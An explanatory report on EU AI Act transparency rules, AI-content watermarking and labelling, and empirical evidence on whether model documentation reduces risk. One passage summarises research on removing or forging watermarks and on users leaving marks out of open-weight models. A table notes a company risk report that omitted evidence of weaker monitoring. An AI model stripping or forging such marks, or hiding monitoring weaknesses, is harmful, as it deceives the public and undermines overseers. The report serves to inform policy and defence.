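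In the medical example, the health firm must build the notice into its chatbot. If a nurse properly reviews each AI draft and sends it herself, the patient is dealing with a person and needs no notice. An AI agent that books appointments by phone must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

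The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed only the duty to mark output, and only for providers of systems already on the market, who had until 2 December to start. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that deployers do not have to label content generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the AI Office covers some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

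### The code on marking and labelling

A voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, explains how to comply with the marking and labelling duties. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board have since assessed it as adequate. The Commission reports that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November, including 103 that had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which had declined to sign the general-purpose code. xAI and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list.

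Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online. Signatories therefore add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there, and texts under 200 tokens need no watermark.

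Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks, although small providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may restrict the tool for chat text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. This avoids some false accusations, but an ordinary reader who suspects that AI wrote a text may have no way to check.

Each tool may recognise only one company's marks. If someone tried 30 tools on a genuine photograph, and each had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 3%. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which tool to use. Some companies already share technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's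 partners in this work.

Detectors for unmarked content are optional, since the drafters considered them too immature to meet the legal requirements.

Deployers who sign the code label deepfakes with the letters "AI", using a free EU icon or an equivalent. Videos show the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that it also appears in clips. Audio begins with a spoken disclaimer. Bontcheva and colleagues report that icons with an added word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable in user tests in several EU countries, but they give no figures.

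### Do the marks survive?

A mark on a social media post helps most readers only if it survives the upload and the platform displays a label. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, tested both steps together in 2025. It posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms that year. Only YouTube disclosed that it was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

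These tests do not show how often platforms removed the mark and how often they ignored one that was still there. They also predate Article 50, which might not have changed the results much because it places no duty on platforms that only distribute other people's content. The European Commission does, however, "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels.

Editing weakens a text watermark gradually. In the example above, if edits return half of the 200 positions to chance, the expected count falls from 130 to 115. That is only 2.1 standard deviations above 100, and about one in 50 unmarked texts would score as high. A text four times as long with the same share of changes would have 460 favoured tokens out of 800, and *z* would be 4.2 again. Experiments also suggest that greater length can make up for editing. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*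 (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase marked text. Detection then took 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Many emails and social media posts are much shorter.

Watermarks are less reliable when someone tries to remove them. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several image watermarks without access to their keys or detectors, after which the best detection rate was 43%. Other researchers have forged watermarks, which could make a person's own work look AI-generated. Marks are therefore more useful for identifying AI content that people share carelessly than content from someone determined to deceive.

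The code requires signatories to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. It sets no maximum error rate, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. As with tests of biological risk, companies' results will be hard to compare until they use the same test, such as a shared set of edited files.

### Do labels change what people believe or share?

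The effect of labelling seems to depend on the content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share.

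*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for AI-generated media in social media posts. In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

This may be because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, whereas a picture of an event is evidence only if the event happened. Both studies surveyed people after brief exposure, so neither shows what happens when people see such labels every day.

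Whether the labels in the first study failed depends on their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues want labels to tell people where content came from, not whether to trust it. By that standard the labels largely succeeded, because nearly everyone in the study understood who had supposedly written the message. But the guidelines also list reducing manipulation as a purpose of Article 50, and a label that leaves a message just as persuasive does little to reduce manipulation.

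### Human text lightly edited by AI

If a doctor writes a leaflet on vaccines and asks an AI to correct the grammar, the AI's provider does not have to mark the result, because the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. A watermark would probably be undetectable anyway. If the AI had a real choice of token at only 20 of 200 positions, the expected count of tokens favoured by the watermark would be 103, well within the range of chance.

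If the AI rewrites half of the leaflet, the provider has to mark it, because the marking duty also covers content that mixes human and AI work. The clinic that publishes the leaflet can still omit the visible label if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the substance, not only the spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

A label could easily mislead readers in such cases. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. They assumed that an AI had done all the work without supervision. A doctor who disclosed a small amount of AI help could therefore lose readers' trust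 in accurate advice. The EU's "modified" icon is an improvement, but a short statement such as "AI translated this leaflet and a doctor checked it" would be better.

### Models whose users can leave out the mark

Article 50 applies to open-source systems as well as commercial ones, but it does not bind a developer that publishes only a model. The European Commission encourages these developers to build marking into their models where feasible. A company that turns the model into an image generator and offers it in the EU is a provider and has to mark the images.

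With open weights, however, users control the software that adds the text watermark described above, so they can leave that step out. Developers can instead try to train a watermark into the weights, but users may be able to weaken it with further training. For open-source systems and models, the code asks signatories only to state in the documentation that users should not remove metadata.

Marking is still useful because most people use a product without modifying it. But someone who wants to deceive others can choose a model that adds no mark, so authorities should not rely on marks to detect fraud or election interference.

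### Unlabelled content that readers take to be human

Much AI content will legally go without a visible label. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media does not have to label it, although the provider of the tool must still add a machine-readable mark. Reviewed news articles and most text that is not about matters of public interest do not need a label either.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 online images are AI-generated, and 180 of those have a mark that readers can see or check. Of the 820 unmarked images, 120 (15%) are AI-generated. If better marking left only 30 AI images unmarked, that share would fall to 4%, but many of those 30 would probably come from people who meant to deceive.

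Labels on some items may also make people trust unlabelled items too much. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this with fact-checking warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. In a second experiment with 1,568 people, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. AI labels may not work in exactly the same way, but the risk is similar.

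The second experiment suggests that attaching signed records of origin to genuine photographs, as well as AI-generated ones, could help. News organisations could do this as soon as a photographer takes a picture. Detection tools could also report "no mark found" instead of "not AI-generated", and state which companies' marks they looked for.

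## Whether documentation and transparency reduce risk

Most experiments on AI labels measured what people believed or shared rather than harm. Direct evidence about how model cards, Model Reports and training summaries affect harm is even scarcer. To judge whether these documents lower risk, one has to examine each step between writing them and preventing an accident.

### The argument for documentation

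A document about a model can lower risk by informing its readers. In the medical example, five things would have to happen:

1. The developer completes the document, including the part on known faults.
2. The document is accurate and mentions the fault that matters, which is that the model often gets doses wrong in Polish.
3. Staff at the health firm find the passage and understand it.
4. They act on it, for instance by blocking questions about doses in Polish.
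5. The block stops patients from taking wrong doses.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). If staff found and understood the passage only 20% of the time, and the other steps stayed at 80%, the figure would fall to about 8%. Adding detail to a document would therefore achieve little if hardly anyone read it.

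Writing a document could also lower risk before anyone reads it, for instance if the developer's staff found the Polish errors while filling in the form and fixed them.

### Do developers complete the documents?

The leading developers disclose less than half of what one group of researchers thinks they should. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern resources such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six.

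| Group | Companies, with some individual scores | Average score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 | IBM and Writer rose; AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 | Amazon −2, Anthropic −5, Google −6, OpenAI −14, Meta −29; DeepSeek and Alibaba are new |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 | Mistral −37; Midjourney and xAI are new |

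The average index score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The latest fall is partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that all scored below average. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

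The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. An outside ranking can evidently get companies to disclose more, but it works less well when they stop taking part.

Signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies. Open companies may be more willing to sign, so the difference does not show that signing made them more open. The index appeared in December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could impose fines, so the new laws may since have changed what companies publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers how 13 organisations publicly document the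 effects of their models. It describes uneven progress and notes that providers increasingly share information privately.

Many smaller developers publish no documentation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025. Of these, 753,881 (33%) had no README, the text file that serves as a model card there. The share was higher in October 2022, when Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 57% of about 75,000 models had no card. The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

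A README file can also be nearly empty. "Information" and "needed" come first in Bajcsy and Keyrouz's list of the most common words in these files. Hugging Face's standard template puts the phrase "More Information Needed" in blank fields. Many developers have therefore probably uploaded the template without filling it in.

Liang and colleagues used keywords to estimate how many of the 32,111 cards in their study had each section.

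| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers seem to write down what they already know, such as how they trained the model, and skip what takes extra work or makes the model look worse. The health firm most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, but even among the most popular models, most model cards lacked them.

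Software generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Automation can therefore help document facts that a computer can measure, such as energy use, but it cannot easily identify why a developer accepted a known fault.

### Is the content accurate, and does it cover what matters?

The transparency index scores what companies disclose but does not establish that their statements are true. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies, found that staff who are short of time copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions unanswered. Those who write the document after finishing the work forget details and make mistakes reconstructing them. Many staff also believe that good documentation does less for their careers than work on the product.

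Developers sometimes leave information out of documentation deliberately. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the leading companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell how much contamination had inflated the scores.

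People have found faults in published documents mostly by comparing them with something else.

| Document | Fault | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation on public platforms | Some files stated the wrong licence | Researchers' analysis of the published files |
| AI21 Labs' disclosures for 2025 | Figures on computation and energy were missing | The company's disclosures for 2024 |
| EU training summaries | Dozens were late or missing | Researchers' searches of providers' websites |
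| Anthropic's public risk report | It left out examples that pointed to weaker monitoring | METR's access to confidential material |
| OpenAI's report on o3 | The test may have been too easy to show an improvement | A harder version of the same test |

If documentation lists the wrong licence, a company could break a model's terms without knowing it, but anyone can look up the correct licence. A false statement about an internal test is much harder to catch because the public has nothing to compare it with. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common errors are. The AI Office could check some of these statements by comparing a company's public summary with the full Model Report.

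### Do people read the documents?

Winecoff and Bogen report that many AI practitioners only skim documentation and then ask for a meeting. This works when the author is a colleague. A health firm, for example, usually cannot call the people who trained the model it uses, so it depends much more on what they wrote. Some technical reports also assume expert knowledge. Comparing several reports can be even harder, as GovAI found with companies' tests for biological risks.

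Some researchers use downloads to judge whether documentation is useful. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked models by downloads and by how many words their README files shared with an early version of NIST's documentation templates. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when the two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Sample | Models with a README | Rank correlation |
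|---|---|---|
| Models spread evenly across the download ranking | 16 | 0.31 |
| The most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | −0.04 |
| Typical models, with fewer than 100,000 downloads | 92 | 0.33 |

With only 16 models, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The result for typical models is more reliable, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in rank. Counting shared words also tends to give long files higher scores, whether or not their content is true.

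Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the correlation disappears among the most popular models because all their developers have invested enough in documentation. This is doubtful, because just 54% of the most popular models passed the study's lenient test, compared with 35% of typical ones. The test required only that a heading partly match one in NIST's model template. A simpler explanation is that people choose famous models for their performance and reputation.

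Even a strong correlation would not show that documentation increases downloads, because developers may document already popular models more carefully. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed model cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models.

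In one batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the comparison group did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. Something other than the cards may also have caused the rise in the smaller batch. The results justify a larger experiment but do not establish whether the cards increase downloads.

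### Why downloads do not measure safety

A good warning should make some people decide against using a model. Suppose 1,000 firms download a model each month, and 100 of them use it to set doses, for which it is unsuitable. The developer could add either of two model cards. Both give clear instructions, which attract 200 new firms with harmless uses, but only one warns against setting doses, which persuades 90 of the 100 firms to choose another model.

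| Card | Downloads per month | Firms that use the model to set doses |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 1,000 | 100 |
| Instructions and a warning | 1,110 | 10 |
| Instructions only | 1,200 | 100 |

The model card without a warning brings in more downloads than the card with one, but also ten times as many dangerous uses. A developer that judged its documentation by downloads would therefore choose the wrong card. Downloads also can't be used to judge documentation for models that companies offer only through an interface, including most of the leading ones. A better measure would be how many customers use a model for something its documentation advises against.

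### Do readers act on what they learn?

Documentation can make people notice problems. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports an experiment in which 23 machine learning engineers considered a plan to use face recognition in jewellery shops to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The plan relied on photographs that mostly showed white men. Boyd gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet about the photographs and asked all 23 to think aloud while they worked.

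| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a direct question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference in unprompted concerns is encouraging, but the sample is small. If datasheets had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. A study would need about 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

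Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, and the one who did not never raised an ethical issue. One who read it became uneasy on learning that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in the photographs. Disclosing that an analysis was not done can therefore be useful, and a form that lets companies skip the question would lose that benefit. But one engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone might already have dealt with the concerns, so documentation can also reassure people without good reason.

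Every engineer without a datasheet raised an issue by the end of the interview, and most did so either unprompted or after a simple question. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of datasheets by asking its staff what could go wrong. Solving a problem is harder than noticing it, and Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners struggled to develop concrete plans with or without documentation.

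People find it easier to act when they only have to choose between products. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data.

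Seeing the accuracy figure helped people avoid poor systems and make better decisions. The effect was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when most systems were poor. Another group, who saw both accuracy and data quality, avoided the poor systems but underused the good ones, handing only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost about 20% compared with handing over every decision.

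Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex and complete reporting. This fits their experiment, in which every figure was true and concerned the task. The health firm's situation is harder because a model could have excellent overall accuracy but give wrong doses in Polish, and the overall figure would hide the fault. A short summary would need to include the worst known result for each main use, as well as the average.

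Disclosing energy use can also change which model people choose. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* reports an experiment with 365 people in which information about energy consumption multiplied the odds of choosing a small, efficient model over a large one by more than 12. If 20% of people would have chosen the small model without that information, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise the share to 75%. But comparing energy use and choosing a smaller model are easier than deciding how to protect patients from an occasional wrong answer.

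### Does writing a document change the writer's decisions?

Amironesei and Dunietz expect documentation to improve decisions inside a company because it brings together information that different teams hold. For instance, staff who have recorded what personal data a dataset contains can later find and delete that data. This is plausible, but Boyd's experiment does not test it, because the engineers only read a datasheet that Boyd had filled in.

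Winecoff and Bogen describe a study by Shen and colleagues that comes closer. Members of Wikipedia communities used a toolkit to discuss competing values and document the trade-offs in AI models. The researchers found that the process led to more informed decisions about the design and use of the models. But the participants also discussed the models, so it is hard to tell how much the documentation contributed.

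For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. They found that the practitioners' existing documentation was largely ad hoc and short-sighted. The practitioners wanted formats they could adapt to their own situation and fit into their existing work. The study can explain why people document badly, but without a comparison group it can't show whether documenting well changes what they build.

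The timing of documentation probably makes a large difference to how much it reduces risk. A model card written in the week after launch cannot affect the decision to launch. It may help with the next model, but only if someone consults it. A standard could require a complete draft before the company decides whether to release the model, and a record of anything the company changed because of the draft.

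Researchers could test this requirement by randomly assigning some teams to finish their documentation before deciding on a release and others to finish it afterwards, then counting how many teams delayed or changed the release. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second did so, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are too few leading AI companies for such a trial, but researchers could recruit from the thousands of developers who publish models on Hugging Face. The result might not carry over to a large company, where a risk team may already ask the questions that the documentation covers.

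### Does any of this lower harm?

None of these studies counted injuries, successful attacks or other harm. Winecoff and Bogen found little empirical evidence that directly links documentation to better governance, and such evidence would still not show that better governance reduces harm. The case that it does therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

Erlei and colleagues draw on research into several kinds of disclosure. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades prominently, their practices improved and customers moved towards those with better grades. Makers of healthier foods tended to label them voluntarily while others often did not, and mandatory labels changed what people bought. Public report cards in healthcare changed how providers behaved and which ones patients chose, but they also led some providers to select patients by risk, since a surgeon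 can get a better score by operating on healthier people.

The restaurant example is only partly a good guide for AI, because an inspector gives the grade, whereas a company writes its own model card. A diner can also understand the grade at a glance and walk to the next restaurant, but the health firm may have spent months building on one model. Erlei and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from products that are comparatively simple to regulate.

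As the healthcare example suggests, an AI company that has to publish its test results could choose easier tests or leave out the languages in which its model does badly. This would raise its published scores without improving the model. Having all companies use the same tests would make this harder, as would requiring them to list the main uses and languages they have not tested.

Defenders of transparency can object that the five-step argument requires too much, because most readers don't need to do anything. If one journalist or researcher finds a serious error and the company fixes it, everyone who uses the model benefits. If 1,000 people read a report and each independently has a 0.5% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%. This is a strong argument for publishing a document even if few customers read it.

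Public scrutiny can reduce risk only from errors that readers can detect in what the company has published, which excludes omissions like those METR found in Anthropic's risk report. Someone must also be able to make the company respond, because reporting an error doesn't make it less dangerous if the company ignores the report.

Developers could measure how documentation affects harm more directly than anyone has so far. A developer that found a fault could send the usual notice to all its business customers, and also send a short, prominent warning with instructions to a randomly chosen half. It could then compare how many customers in each group fixed the problem and how many wrong answers reached their users. No customer would receive less information than usual, and the developer would learn whether a clearer document prevents errors.
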